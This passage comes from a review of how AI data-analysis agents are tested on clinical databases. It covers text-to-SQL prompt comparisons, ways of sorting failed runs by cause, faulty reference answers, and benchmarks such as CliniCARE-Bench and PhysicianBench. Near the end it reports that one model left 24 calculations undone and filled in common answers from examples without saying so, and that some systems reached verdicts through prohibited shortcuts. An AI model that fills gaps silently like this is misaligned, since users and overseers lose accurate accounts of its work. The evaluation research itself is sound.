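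The effect of a prompt can also depend on the rest of the agent. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) compared two designs on a database of 8.6 million Chicago crime reports. The simple design wrote a query and ran it. The full design also filtered out questions that seemed irrelevant, checked each query before running it, and retried if the check failed. The researchers tested both designs with four prompts, running 96 questions five times for each combination. The table shows average accuracy.

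| Prompt | Simple design | Full design |
|---|---|---|
| One general sentence | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Explicit rules | 93.1% | 86.2% |
| Rules and one example | 91.9% | 86.7% |
| Rules and four examples | 91.5% | 87.5% |

With the one-sentence prompt, a third of the simple design's queries failed to run, mostly because the model left out the quotation marks that this database requires around capitalised column names. Retrying fixed such errors in the full design. The explicit rules prevented most of them, so there was little left for retries to fix. With those rules, the main difference between the designs was the relevance filter, which wrongly rejected eight of the 96 questions in every run. For example, it rejected "Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?" because the question contained none of the phrases on its list, such as "how many".

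With a bare prompt, telling an agent to reason through hypotheses might lead it to inspect the database and notice a quoting error, which would make the instruction look valuable. A single rule about quotation marks could produce the same gain more simply. Testers should therefore try the instruction on an agent that already has a good prompt.

### What the data can and cannot settle

The instruction should help most when there are several plausible explanations and the data can separate them. Bayes' rule shows why the agent needs to state its predictions. For two explanations, A and B,

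odds of A over B after a check = odds before × (chance of the result if A is true / chance of the result if B is true)

Suppose the manager considers delayed samples and kidney disease equally likely causes of the high potassium results, and the agent finds that the share of kidney patients hasn't changed. If this finding has a 90% chance under the delay explanation and a 10% chance under the kidney explanation, the ratio is 9 and the probability of delay rises from 50% to 90%. Confirming that high results became more common in March would leave the odds unchanged, because that finding is equally likely under both explanations and the ratio is 1.

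Reasoning through hypotheses also looks promising for value mismatches, where the search term differs from the term in the data. If a search for Lopressor finds no patients, searching for its generic name, metoprolol, can show whether the data really has no patients on the drug.

An agent told to reason through hypotheses still can't work out a definition that only the user knows. The cancer registry contains the same records whether the doctor wants the 60% or the 66.7%, so the ratio is 1. The agent's chance of choosing the intended reading stays the same unless it finds a clue elsewhere, such as in the hospital's documentation.

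The data can still show whether the choice matters. Yin and colleagues use the request "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas". The answer has two rows if the price applies to both, and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. Running both queries shows that the agent needs to ask which was meant. If they had returned the same rows, it could have answered without asking.

Listing the readings can therefore improve a reply without raising its score, unless the test gives credit for labelled answers and useful questions, as the scoring rule described earlier does.

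The instruction also carries risks. If an agent tests ten false explanations, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The agent should report how many it tried and, where possible, confirm any that pass on data it hasn't used. The true explanation may also be missing from the list. And an agent can write out a careful list but never revise its first interpretation, in which case the extra text makes a guess look more thorough than it was.

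### A fair test

A fair test would cross the wording of the question with the instruction, so that every question appears in a precise and a vague version and the agent answers both versions under each instruction. The baseline prompt should not mention hypotheses at all, unlike the baselines in the two direct tests above. Testers also need a control instruction, such as "check your work carefully before answering", because any request for more effort might help. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

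| Instruction | Precise questions | Vague questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 60% |
| Check your work | 86% | 62% |
| Hypotheses | 85% | 70% |

Compared with no instruction, telling the agent to reason through hypotheses appears to add 10 points on vague questions. Compared with the control, it adds 8 points on vague questions and subtracts 1 on precise ones. The effect is therefore 9 points larger on vague questions than on precise ones, a difference called the *interaction*.

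Testers should give the agent the same limits on text, tool calls and time under every instruction, and report how much of each it used. An agent that tests three explanations may run three times as many queries, and could do better for that reason alone. It also helps to compare its answer with the most common answer from several ordinary runs that together use the same amount of computation.

Each combination needs repeated runs in random order. Rao and colleagues ran each combination five times, which is a good model, but they finished all the runs of the simple design before starting the full one. They found that their scores for the agents' written answers were confounded with run order, so they did not compare those scores.

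The test also needs many questions, because an interaction is a difference between two differences. Suppose exactly one of the two instructions leads to a right answer on 20% of questions in each wording. If the two effects are independent, the interaction's 95% margin of error is about 12 points with 100 questions and 5 points with about 600. Repeated runs would reduce these numbers somewhat.

Testers should report the accuracy of the final answer as the main result and any score for the written reasoning separately. They should also divide the vague questions into those the data can settle and those that depend on the user's definition. If the instruction works by making the agent test hypotheses, accuracy against a single reference answer should rise only in the first group. A similar rise in both groups would suggest another cause, such as a habit of choosing the most conventional definition.

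## Sorting wrong answers by cause

An accuracy score shows how often an agent fails but not what to fix. If a hospital's questions are vague, the hospital should reword them, but if the agent fetches the wrong records, it needs a better retrieval tool. If the reference answer is wrong, the agent may not need fixing at all. To find out which applies, someone has to read the failed runs and sort them by cause. Sorting also tests the assumption that agents fail mainly because people phrase their questions vaguely.

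### How to read a failed run

The record of a run contains the question, each tool call with its result, and the final reply. The reader should make five checks, in this order.

| Check | What to do | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Recompute it from the data and look for ties | It is wrong, or another answer is equally right |
| Reading | Write down the exact analysis the agent attempted | It differs from the intended analysis |
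| Data | Count the rows and patients at each step | Records are missing, extra or duplicated |
| Code | Compare each filter, join and formula with the agent's reading | The code doesn't do what the agent set out to do |
| Final statement | Compare the reply with the last output | The number, unit or direction has changed |

The order of the checks matters because each depends on the ones before it. The later checks are of little use if the reference answer is wrong. An agent that chose another interpretation of the question will correctly retrieve different records, so a reviewer who starts with the records will wrongly blame the retrieval.

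When an agent interprets a question differently than intended, an expert who hasn't seen the reference answer should decide whether the question can be read that way. If it can, the wording is at fault. Otherwise, the agent misread the question, and clearer wording may not help.

Many failed runs contain more than one fault. Suppose an agent answers the EGFR question with 75% instead of 60% because it left out the four patients without scans and counted three patients' responses twice, which gives 27/36. Putting the four patients back gives 27/40, or 67.5%, and removing the duplicates then gives the correct 24/40. The reader should fix the first fault, rerun everything after it, and repeat until the answer is correct. The reader should also record every fault and count the first as the main cause. Here, the first fault is leaving out the four patients, which is a misreading if the question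 stated the rule for missing scans and a fault in the question's wording if it didn't.

### When the reference answer is at fault

The agent was hardly to blame for one failed run from EHR-Complex, the test on the full MIMIC-IV database. It had to find the five drugs that doctors had prescribed in the most admissions with a particular diagnosis and laboratory test. It found acetaminophen (31 admissions), a saline flush (29), carbamazepine (25), heparin (24) and atorvastatin (23). The reference answer has the same first four drugs, but its fifth is docusate sodium, which was also prescribed in 23 admissions.

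The question gave no rule for breaking ties, so the agent could not have known which drug to name. Qiao and colleagues classed the failure as an answer-format error, partly because the reply left out the number of admissions for each drug. A question writer can avoid the problem by accepting either drug, asking for the top four, or stating a rule. In several of their benchmark questions, Ma and colleagues tell the agent to break ties alphabetically, a rule that would have put atorvastatin ahead of docusate.

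Another failed run has two faults, only one of which is clearly the agent's. The agent had to count the patients with a specific asthma code who later had an admission with a certain hormone test and a prescription for acetaminophen. It answered 33, and the reference answer is 15. The agent mistakenly included all asthma codes, although the question named one. It also accepted any drug name containing "acetaminophen", while the reference query accepts only that exact name. If the database lists an injectable form under a longer name, a clinician would probably want to include it, so the agent's choice may be better than the reference's.

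Invalid questions seem to be fairly rare in EHR-Complex. The four stronger configurations Qiao and colleagues used to check the test all failed on the same 954 of its 3,915 questions. Two annotators reviewed 500 of these and, after discussing their disagreements, judged 25 (5%) invalid. If the rate is similar among the rest, about 48 of the 954 are invalid, or just over 1% of the test.

The annotators rarely agreed on which questions were faulty. One rejected 25 and the other 24, and they disagreed on 35, so they both rejected only 7 of the 42 that at least one of them rejected. The invalid share is 1.4% if both must object and 8.4% if one objection is enough. They disagreed mainly about the wording of time periods, what unit to count and how broad a medical code should be, which are common sources of vagueness. They also saw the reference query while judging, so they may have missed other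 ways to read the questions.

The two text-to-SQL sets discussed earlier have much higher error rates, 52.8% for BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% for Spider 2.0-Snow. Anyone who sorts failures on these sets without checking the reference answers could blame the agent for many of the builders' mistakes.

### Questions taken from a lung-cancer paper

The best evidence that vague wording causes wrong answers comes from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. In *Evaluation of an agentic LLM chatbot for clinico-genomic analysis*, Thiriveedi and Kehl (2026) tested an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on a public dataset of lung-cancer patients. They took 118 questions from a published paper, of which 92 asked for the size of a patient group and 26 for a statistical result. A reply was correct if it came within 10% of the published figure. The agent answered 50 of the 118 questions correctly (42.37%).

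The abstract describes a set of 125 questions but reports results for 118, without explaining the difference. The seven missing questions would have little effect on accuracy, which would have been 40.0% if the agent had failed them all and 45.6% if it had got them all right.

A 10% tolerance allows some error in counts for large groups but none in counts below ten. Small discrepancies may therefore explain some failures on small groups but not on large ones. The failures may also share causes. For example, a single misunderstanding of who has advanced disease could account for several of the 68 wrong answers.

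Thiriveedi and Kehl reviewed the 68 wrong answers by hand and found no obvious source of error for 23 of them (33.8%). In their conclusion, they attribute the agent's limitations to inconsistent reasoning, clinical concepts that weren't fully clarified, and published analysis plans that need to be specified more clearly. The last two are both forms of vagueness, but they don't say there how many failures each one caused.

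The 23 unexplained failures make any estimate harder. The agent may have made mistakes that nobody noticed, or the paper's researchers may have excluded some patients without saying so, leaving the agent without information it needed. To find out which, a tester could get the original analysis code, add any missing details to the question and run the agent again. If the answer then matched the paper, the missing details would be the likely cause.

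### Detailed plans that agents did not follow

The macular degeneration study from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital comes close to this comparison. Wu and colleagues did 27 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nine runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received a short description of three outcomes, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it received a detailed plan that the researchers wrote.

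The detailed plan prevented most of the errors in choosing which eyes to include. Only two of the nine runs with the agent's own plan included the correct 5,978 eyes for the first outcome, compared with seven of the eight completed runs with the detailed plan. (Wu and colleagues write that all the completed runs did, but their run-by-run results show one with 5,809.) Missing detail in the agent's own plan therefore probably caused most of the wrong counts.

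The statistical models still contained errors. The detailed plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the model and the reason for it, but the agent included the number in all eight completed runs. Four of those runs gave a hazard ratio between 1.22 and 1.26 for starting vision, while the reference value was 1.43. This ratio compares how quickly eyes reach good vision when their starting vision differs by five letters on an eye chart. The instruction was explicit, so vague wording can't be the cause. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models follow instructions to include something more reliably than instructions to leave something out. In one earlier run, the agent's own plan excluded the injection count, but its code included it.

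The other four runs with the detailed plan made the same mistake but still came very close to 1.43. A test that scored only this number would have passed them, so testers should read some passing runs as well as failed ones.

Some results looked wrong but were correct in a different unit. Five runs without the detailed plan reported a hazard ratio of 1.075. This is the ratio per letter, and 1.075⁵ is 1.44, almost exactly the reference value per five letters. Wu and colleagues classify this error as a lack of clinical judgement, because five letters is the conventional unit. A reader could reasonably blame the agent's instructions instead, since they described the outcomes only briefly and didn't give the unit.

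Repeating the analysis would not have exposed these errors. The mistake with the inequality recurred in all six runs in two of Claude's three operating modes, and two of those runs gave identical results. The median time to good vision was 2.03 to 2.04 years in every completed run, whether or not the agent had included the right eyes. A hospital that compared repeated runs or checked only the medians could have concluded that the analysis was reliable.

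Inspecting the code and intermediate tables works better. Wu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's formula with the plan line by line and checking the number of rows. In the run that reversed one of the study's findings, the agent had divided the follow-up into 83,088 rows, while the reference analysis had 35,949. A reader who knew roughly how many rows to expect could have spotted this without knowing the correct hazard ratio.

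The published reference analysis failed to account for patients who contributed both eyes, and several variables violated an assumption of the model. An agent that accounted for those patients would get different confidence intervals and could lose points for it. Claude hardly ever checked such assumptions on its own, but did so in 17 of 18 later runs when Wu and colleagues told it to. This kind of failure does depend on the instructions, although a good analyst would have checked without being told.

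### Identical requests with different results

An agent can also understand a request but fail to retrieve the data. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an article Anthropic published in June, describes a test of 120 precise requests for virus sequences from NCBI Virus, a large public collection. One request asks for sequences of a particular Ebola virus from human samples collected in Africa between two dates. It also sets a minimum length, limits the number of unreadable bases and excludes samples grown in a laboratory.

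The manually verified count for this request was 266 sequences. Claude Sonnet 4 received the same request three times and returned 106, 15 and 5. These errors affected the later analysis. When researchers gathered the sequences by hand, the outbreak's most recent common ancestor was dated to January 2014. The agent's set of 106 looked plausible but had no sequences from Guinea, and using it moved the date to April. Using another of the agent's sets moved the date to 1922.

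Luebbert attributes most of this variation to how the database works. Much of its filtering is available only on its website, so an agent has to combine several other services and then filter the results itself. Agents found too few sequences when they didn't download all of a large result, and too many when they applied a filter incorrectly. They also did worse when a request had more than three or four filters.

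The six agents' average accuracies ranged from 16.9% to 91.3% without a specialized tool. Luebbert's team then gave them gget virus, which reproduces the website's filters and downloads complete results. Accuracy rose above 90% for every agent, with GPT-5.5 reaching 99.7%, and repeated runs became much more consistent. Because the requests stayed the same, unclear wording can't explain most of the original failures.

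The tool may have helped with interpretation as well as retrieval. Agents had struggled with database fields whose meaning depends on convention, and the tool contains the correct rules for using them, so some of the gain could come from clarifying what a filter means. But agents that misread a filter have misunderstood the database, and rewording the request would be a clumsy way to fix that.

### Failure categories in larger benchmarks

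Ma and colleagues sorted failures on a larger scale in their Data Agent Benchmark, the set of 104 questions that each draw on several databases. Two of the researchers read 30 failed runs and defined categories. GPT-5 then sorted 196 wrong answers into those categories, and GPT-5.4 repeated the sorting as a check.

| Category | Example | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong implementation | A search for a publication year matches part of a book's ISBN | 57% | 44% |
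| Wrong plan | The agent ignores a requirement that books have a perfect rating | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | The agent looks for a book's language in the wrong column | 11% | 13% |
| No attempt | The agent refuses without using a tool | 1% | 1% |

The judge was told to choose at least one category for every run, but none of the categories covers vague questions or faulty reference answers, so it could not attribute a failure to either. However, two researchers had independently solved every question and reworded the ambiguous ones, so most of the remaining failures were probably the agents' own. For example, all three agents failed every time on questions about patents in the main experiment. The dates appeared in the text in many forms, such as "March the 18th, 2019", and the agents' search patterns never covered them all.

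However, the line between a wrong plan and a wrong implementation is unclear. One question asks which decade's books have the highest average rating. An agent averaged the ratings for each book and then averaged those averages, while the reference answer averages all the ratings together. Ma and colleagues call this a wrong plan. But their instructions to the judge give a nearly identical mistake, dividing by the number of items instead of the number of records, as an example of wrong implementation. This may help explain why the two judges' shares differ by 11 to 13 percentage points. A human reader's labels matched GPT-5's exactly in only 20 of 30 runs, although the human and both judges ranked the categories in the same order.

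The question about decades may also have two defensible readings. If a decade has one book with 100 ratings that average 4.0 and another with two ratings of 5.0, averaging all the ratings gives 4.02, while averaging the two books' averages gives 4.5. The wording allows either method, so a reader could reasonably blame it for a wrong answer instead of the agent.

Qiao and colleagues include a category for misunderstanding the request. They read more than 50 failures from each of two models and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the rest of the 3,814. Kimi-K2.5 failed most often because it misunderstood the request (38%), followed by failure to find the right medical code (29%). GPT-4.1 failed most often because of faulty query logic (41%), followed by medical codes (32%), so misunderstandings caused at most 27% of its failures. The two models answered the same questions, so the mix of causes depends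 on the agent as well as the wording of the questions. In EHR-ChatQA, too, the main causes were missed database terms and faulty queries.

An agent can misunderstand a clear question. One question in EHR-Complex asked how many chloride tests a patient had during the hospital stay that followed their first stay with "ICD-9 diagnosis code 496". The answer is 7. The agent took 496 for an intensive care stay identifier and found no such stay. It then searched for identifiers containing 496, and later for guesses such as 30496496, until it had used all 50 turns. It never reconsidered what 496 meant, although the question called it a diagnosis code and every empty result was evidence against the agent's reading.

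Qiao and colleagues label this failure "stuck in loop" because repetition took up most of the run. Under the five checks, misreading would be the main cause because it came first. Rewording the question would probably not have helped much. Telling the agent to reconsider its reading after two or three empty results might work better.

Qiao and colleagues class another failure as a misunderstanding, though it is harder to say who was at fault. The question asked for the most common "last care units" during patients' second admissions. The agent listed only intensive-care units, while the reference answer covers all hospital wards. But the agent had used a column called `last_careunit` in the table of intensive-care stays, and a competent analyst new to the database could have done the same.

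### How much failure comes from wording

The share of failures blamed on wording can vary several-fold depending on how failures are sorted. In EHR-Complex, about 5% of the audited hard questions were invalid, but misunderstandings of all kinds made up 38% of Kimi-K2.5's failures. In the Data Agent Benchmark, the share is zero by definition. It could be as high as 31% or 42%, depending on the judge, if every wrong plan reflected a defensible alternative reading of the question, but this is very unlikely because some of those plans ignored explicit requirements.

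The cause assigned to a wrong answer also depends on who does the sorting. A question's author may count any reading they didn't intend as a mistake. An eye specialist may think it obvious that a hazard ratio should be per five letters on an eye chart, while a statistician from another field would say that the question should have specified the unit. A model used as a judge can assign only the categories it is given.

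Testers can avoid much of this dispute by comparing precise and vague versions of the same questions. If accuracy is *P* on the precise versions and *V* on the vague ones, the share of failures on the vague versions that is due to wording is roughly

(*P* − *V*) / (1 − *V*)

In SLEUTHBENCH, agents with only Python failed 37.9% of the questions in business wording. The failure rate was 5 points lower with technical wording, a difference equal to 13% of those failures. For feature questions, the difference was 18.2 points, or 27% of failures. These are net figures because some business versions contained helpful hints, so better wording could prevent a larger share of individual failures.

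Vague phrasing is therefore probably not the main cause of failure on carefully written question sets. A reasonable estimate is that it causes a tenth to a quarter of failures on mixed data-analysis questions, although the evidence is thin. The share could be much larger for questions taken from published papers or asked by busy staff. The Dana-Farber results are consistent with a large share but do not establish one.

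The share of failures caused by vague wording should also rise as agents improve. Suppose a weak agent gets 40% of precise questions and 25% of vague ones right. It fails 75% of the vague questions, and wording accounts for 15 of those 75 points, or 20%. If a strong agent gets 95% and 60% right, wording accounts for 35 of its 40 points of failure on vague questions, or 88%. Most of the studies above used models weaker than today's, so vague wording may already cause a larger share of failures than they suggest.

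A hospital can read a random sample of its own agent's failures to estimate the share caused by question wording, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If wording caused 10 of 50 independent failures, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Two people should sort the same runs separately, and at least one should judge the agent's reading of the question before seeing the reference answer. If their estimates differ widely, the hospital should report both and look at the disputed questions first, because those are probably the ones that need rewording.

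## What a score can and cannot say about clinical use

After a hospital has tested an agent and classified its errors, it still has to decide which tasks to give the agent. A score of 90% might be good enough for one job and far too low for another, depending on who checks the answers and what happens when one is wrong.

### Three uses of the same agent

Research on stored records is the least risky use. An epidemiologist who asks an agent to count patients on a new drug can spend a week reading the query and comparing the count with another source before anyone relies on the result. A good score on questions with known answers shows that the agent can find the right tables and calculate correctly on similar questions, which is a fair reason to use it as an assistant. The researcher still has to choose the comparison groups, because the score doesn't measure whether a study is well designed.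 Someone also has to read the code, since errors like those in the macular degeneration analysis can look like findings.

Routine reporting includes monthly quality figures and submissions to disease registries. Known-answer tests suit this use best, because the questions stay the same and the hospital can specify each one fully. But a mistake will recur in every report. An overall score can also hide weak fields, as in the cardiac registry study, where accuracy was much lower on timing and clinical interpretation than on whether a patient received a drug. The hospital needs to compare the agent with trained staff on its own records, field by field, and to keep auditing it. If staff recheck 300 randomly chosen entries and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but if they find none in only 30 entries, it could still be close to 10%.

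A known-answer score supports much less when an agent is used for decisions about a patient. It can show that the agent retrieves a kidney test result correctly, but not that it would decide correctly whether to change the patient's drugs. Skill at analysis doesn't guarantee good decisions. In TrialAgentBench, agents that analysed trials well made worse development decisions than a set of fixed rules. A doctor may also act on the agent's answer within minutes, which leaves little time to check it. This use needs evidence from studies in which clinicians work with the agent while caring for patients.

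Ahn recommends interpreting evidence about clinical agents according to how far it is from an action that affects a patient. That distance can shrink without the software changing. For example, a list of patients overdue for a blood test is research when it ends up as a percentage in a paper, but it becomes part of care when a nurse uses it to decide whom to call.

### Why a score may not carry over

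The simplest reason is that staff ask different questions from the ones in the test. Suppose an agent is right on 95% of precise questions and 60% of vague ones, and 70% of the questions in a hospital are vague. (These numbers are illustrative.) Its expected accuracy in the hospital is

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60% = 70.5%

A developer who tested the agent only on precise questions would have reported 95% accuracy. Raising that to 97% would add only 0.6 points to overall accuracy. If the hospital instead gave staff a short form asking for the population, period and denominator, and this halved the share of vague questions, overall accuracy would rise to about 83% with the same agent.

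The choice of database can also affect the result, even within one hospital. *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* (Bellucci, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group used an agent at the University of California, San Francisco, to repeat their own published safety study of two multiple sclerosis drugs. The original study used the university's clinical data warehouse, while the repeat used the university's records in OMOP, a standard layout that lets different hospitals run the same queries. For low antibody levels, a side effect, the hazard ratio between the drugs was 2.72 in the original and 1.85 in the repeat, where it was no longer statistically significant. Bellucci and colleagues think the conversion to OMOP lost some laboratory results. Chance could also explain the difference, because the repeat's confidence interval ran from 0.67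 to 5.10.

Known-answer tests are poor at detecting missing records, because the reference answer usually comes from the same incomplete data the agent uses. If some patients had their follow-up scans at another hospital, the agent's query and the expert's query will both count them as having had no follow-up scan, and the agent will get full marks for an answer that is wrong about the patients.

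A score also doesn't show how many errors users will catch. In the example above, 29.5% of answers are wrong. If staff notice one wrong answer in three, about 20% of all answers are still wrong when someone uses them. Users might check a better agent's answers less. Ahn cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The survey can't show that confidence was the cause, but it is a reason to measure accuracy after users check the answers as well as before.

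Finally, accuracy gives every error the same weight. Suppose a drug is recalled and a hospital needs a list of everyone who took it. The numbers below are invented and assume that missing a patient who took the drug does 50 times as much harm as calling one who didn't.

| Agent | Patients missed | Patients wrongly included | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 21 | 70 |
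| B | 10 | 1 | 11 | 501 |

Agent B makes about half as many errors as Agent A but does seven times as much harm. The weight of 50 is a judgement, and clinicians should choose it before they see the results. The ranking could reverse for a different task, such as using the list to decide who receives a risky treatment, where wrongly including someone could be the worse mistake.

### Tests closer to clinical practice

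Several tests from 2026 come closer to clinical work than questions about a database do. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had agents audit individual patients' records. It has 25 scenarios, each applied to 30 patients in MIMIC-IV, for 750 cases. In one scenario, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, consults clinical guidelines and returns one of four verdicts.

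The possible verdicts are "yes", "no" and two kinds of "indeterminate". "Indeterminate: lack of data" is correct if more data could settle the question, for example when nobody measured the patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, after the scan. "Indeterminate: medically ambiguous" is correct if the question needs a specialist's interpretation, for example when the patient was on long-term dialysis, because creatinine then no longer reflects how well the patient's own kidneys work.

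The best of 16 systems, which used GPT-5.5, gave the correct verdict in 76.1% of cases, and the worst in 65.3%. These averages are a poor guide to accuracy on any one task. Average accuracy across the systems ranged from 91.7% on a scenario about goals at the end of life to 37.1% on one about the severity of pneumonia, and 14 of the 16 systems had the highest score on at least one scenario. A hospital that wants help with a particular audit would learn more from the results for that audit, though 30 cases are too few to separate systems with similar scores.

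All 16 systems gave definite answers too readily. They answered "yes" or "no" in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases where the correct verdict was indeterminate, but wrongly declined to decide in only 7.3% to 16.5% of cases where it was "yes" or "no". How much this matters depends on how often the record is inconclusive. At GPT-5.5's rate of 38.7%, unjustified definite answers would be about 8% of all verdicts if a fifth of the cases were indeterminate, and 19% if half were. Chatrath and colleagues chose their mix of cases to make a useful test, so it does not reflect how common indeterminate cases are in a hospital.

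In one case, a patient with cirrhosis, a severe liver disease, arrived confused and with fluid in the abdomen. AI systems had to decide whether the record established what had triggered the confusion. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain in a shorter account, also titled *CliniCARE-Bench*, that the systems found real triggers, including a medicine the patient had stopped taking. But the most dangerous trigger is infection of the abdominal fluid, and nobody had taken a sample to test for it, so the correct verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of them ruled out the infection.

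The reference verdicts are uncertain. Three agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each case using detailed criteria that clinicians had checked, and the majority verdict became the reference. Clinicians reviewed a sample of these verdicts and agreed with all 46 that were unanimous, but with only 18 of the 24 that had split two to one. The whole set had 183 split verdicts. If clinicians rejected a quarter of those as well, they would disagree with about 46 reference verdicts, and an agent that always agreed with the clinicians would score about 94%.

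The clinicians also read the three agents' reports instead of searching the records themselves, so they could have missed evidence that all three agents missed. Because GPT-5.5 helped set the reference verdicts, its half-point lead over Claude Opus 5 is little evidence that it performs better.

In *PhysicianBench*, agents also have to act on what they find. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) at Stanford adapted its 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. In one task, a patient whose adrenal glands produce too little cortisol reports worsening fatigue. The agent has to find the patient's lab results and current hydrocortisone dose, decide whether the dose is adequate, propose a new one, create a referral to a cardiologist and write a plan. Each task has several checkpoints, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

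GPT-5.5 again did best, completing 46% of the tasks on average, but it completed only 28% of them in all three runs. The test is strict because an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it. There are 670 checkpoints, an average of 6.7 per task, so if they were independent, an agent that passed 89% of them would complete about 46% of the tasks. That strictness is reasonable here because a correct diagnosis followed by the wrong dose could still harm the patient.

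A test that covers only retrieval and calculation would miss most of the failures on the Stanford team's *PhysicianBench*, which suggests that it leaves out much of clinical work. On the benchmark's leaderboard, clinical reasoning accounts for about 52% of failed checkpoints across the 12 models, and data retrieval accounts for 10% to 15%, depending on the model. These shares partly reflect how many checkpoints of each kind the builders wrote, so they don't prove that retrieval is easy.

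The current version of Microsoft's *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes newer models. It gave six agents one attempt at each of 75 tasks, which range from querying records to reading scans. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 50.7%. The older Opus 5 completed 32.0%, so scores are rising quickly.

The results for each type of task are more useful than the total score. Opus 5.5 completed all six tasks that required answering questions from records, but only four of the eight that required finding errors planted in a set of tables with more than 800,000 rows. An agent can therefore answer questions from a database well and still miss errors in the data. No agent completed more than three of the ten CT tasks or two of the ten MRI tasks.

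Even the perfect result on record questions calls for some caution. The sixth task combines the questions from the other five, so the six tasks contain only 51 different questions. The agents also received worked examples, which would rarely come with a doctor's question, and Opus 5.5 used them to learn the expected calculation conventions.

An older model, Opus 5, also made a serious silent error on the combined task. It answered 48 of the 51 questions correctly when they came in separate tasks, but only 27 when they came together. It had left 24 calculations undone and filled in the most common answers from the examples. A hospital that asks for a long report in one request could get the same kind of invented entries, so it should test the agent on requests of realistic length.

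Reading long records also remains difficult for the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests whether models can combine information from long, fragmented medical records, as insurance reviewers do. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each have 41.7%.

### Supervised agents on hospital records in San Francisco

The San Francisco work is one of the closest examples of the first use, research on stored records. Bellucci and colleagues built MedCP, software that connects a language model to the de-identified records of more than six million patients and to SPOKE, a database of known links between diseases, genes, drugs and other biomedical concepts. The researcher can inspect every query behind an answer.

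The agent cannot change the records. It is instructed to write only queries that read data, the software rejects queries that contain commands for changing data, and the database account has no permission to make changes. The account restriction would still protect the records if the other two safeguards failed. The queries run inside the health system's network, and the model receives only de-identified or aggregate results.

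Before running the system, a doctor and an informatics researcher wrote 100 questions at ten levels of difficulty. An easy one was how many patients received a statin in the past year. One of the hardest was which side effects of a class of Parkinson's drugs are more common within six months of starting them. A physician and a bioinformatician graded each reply as 0 (wrong or misleading), 1 (mostly correct) or 2 (fully correct). The table shows the average grades.

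| Model | Data available | Easier half | Harder half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Records only | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | Records and SPOKE | 1.53 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Records only | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Records and SPOKE | 1.54 | 0.49 |

SPOKE improved both models' overall scores, but harder questions remained a problem. Typical errors included wrong denominators, misaligned time windows and misclassified treatments or outcomes. In one reply, GPT-5.5 estimated how many patients stopped taking a type of antidepressant without first checking that they were new users. The graders gave this a 1 because the estimate was still useful. They gave another reply a 0 because problems with truncated data, the choice of patients and the units for potassium made the requested trend meaningless.

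The evaluation showed that agents can work on a large hospital database within its security rules and often give useful answers to simple research questions. The graders were looking for mistakes, but a busy researcher might accept a plausible wrong answer, so the results don't show how well supervision works. The graders also judged the replies without comparing them with answers fixed in advance, and the evaluation did not compare the agents with human analysts.

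The team also used MedCP to repeat published studies, with less than an hour of active work each. Such studies are usually said to take "weeks or months", but that is a general estimate, not a timed comparison, and the original papers had already supplied the study designs. Speed also can't make up for a lack of patients. When the team repeated a study of diabetes drugs and dementia, the hospital had 523 matched pairs of patients, compared with 16,271 in the original. The hazard ratio was 0.71, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 1.56, so the result was compatible with a large benefit, no effect or considerable harm. Bellucci and colleagues rightly decline to treat it as independent confirmation of the original finding of no difference.

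### Scoring the process as well as the answer

In *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (*PLOS Medicine*, July 2026), Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues argue that final answers are not enough for testing medical agents. They point out that a doctor who sees a patient with abdominal pain chooses each test based on the previous results. Two agents might both diagnose appendicitis, one of them after ordering several unnecessary scans. A benchmark that scores only the diagnosis would give them the same score.

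Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues would also score whether each action makes sense at that point, whether the agent acts safely (for example, by looking for reasons a patient shouldn't have a treatment before recommending it), and whether it wastes tests, referrals or money. Because several approaches can be acceptable, they want experts to define a range of good practice instead of one correct path. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that patients' preferences can reasonably lead to different decisions, but that a different answer still has to be safe and consistent with the evidence.

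Two systems can give correct answers at similar rates but differ in how often they use unacceptable shortcuts to reach them. In CliniCARE-Bench, clinicians listed prohibited shortcuts for each scenario, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone. When Chatrath and colleagues gave credit only to correct verdicts reached without such a shortcut, every system's score fell, by 4.8 to 14.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.7% to 57.9% and GPT-5.5 from 76.1% to 71.3%, so the gap between them grew from 3.4 to 13.4 points.

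An agent can earn process credit and still give the wrong answer. In the cirrhosis case, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to get credit for flagging the missing fluid test, yet it still answered with a definite "no". Process scores also usually depend on model judges, and when five judges graded the same CliniCARE-Bench runs, they disagreed substantially on 16% of the criteria. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would be expensive, and that developers could still train agents to score well without making them more useful.

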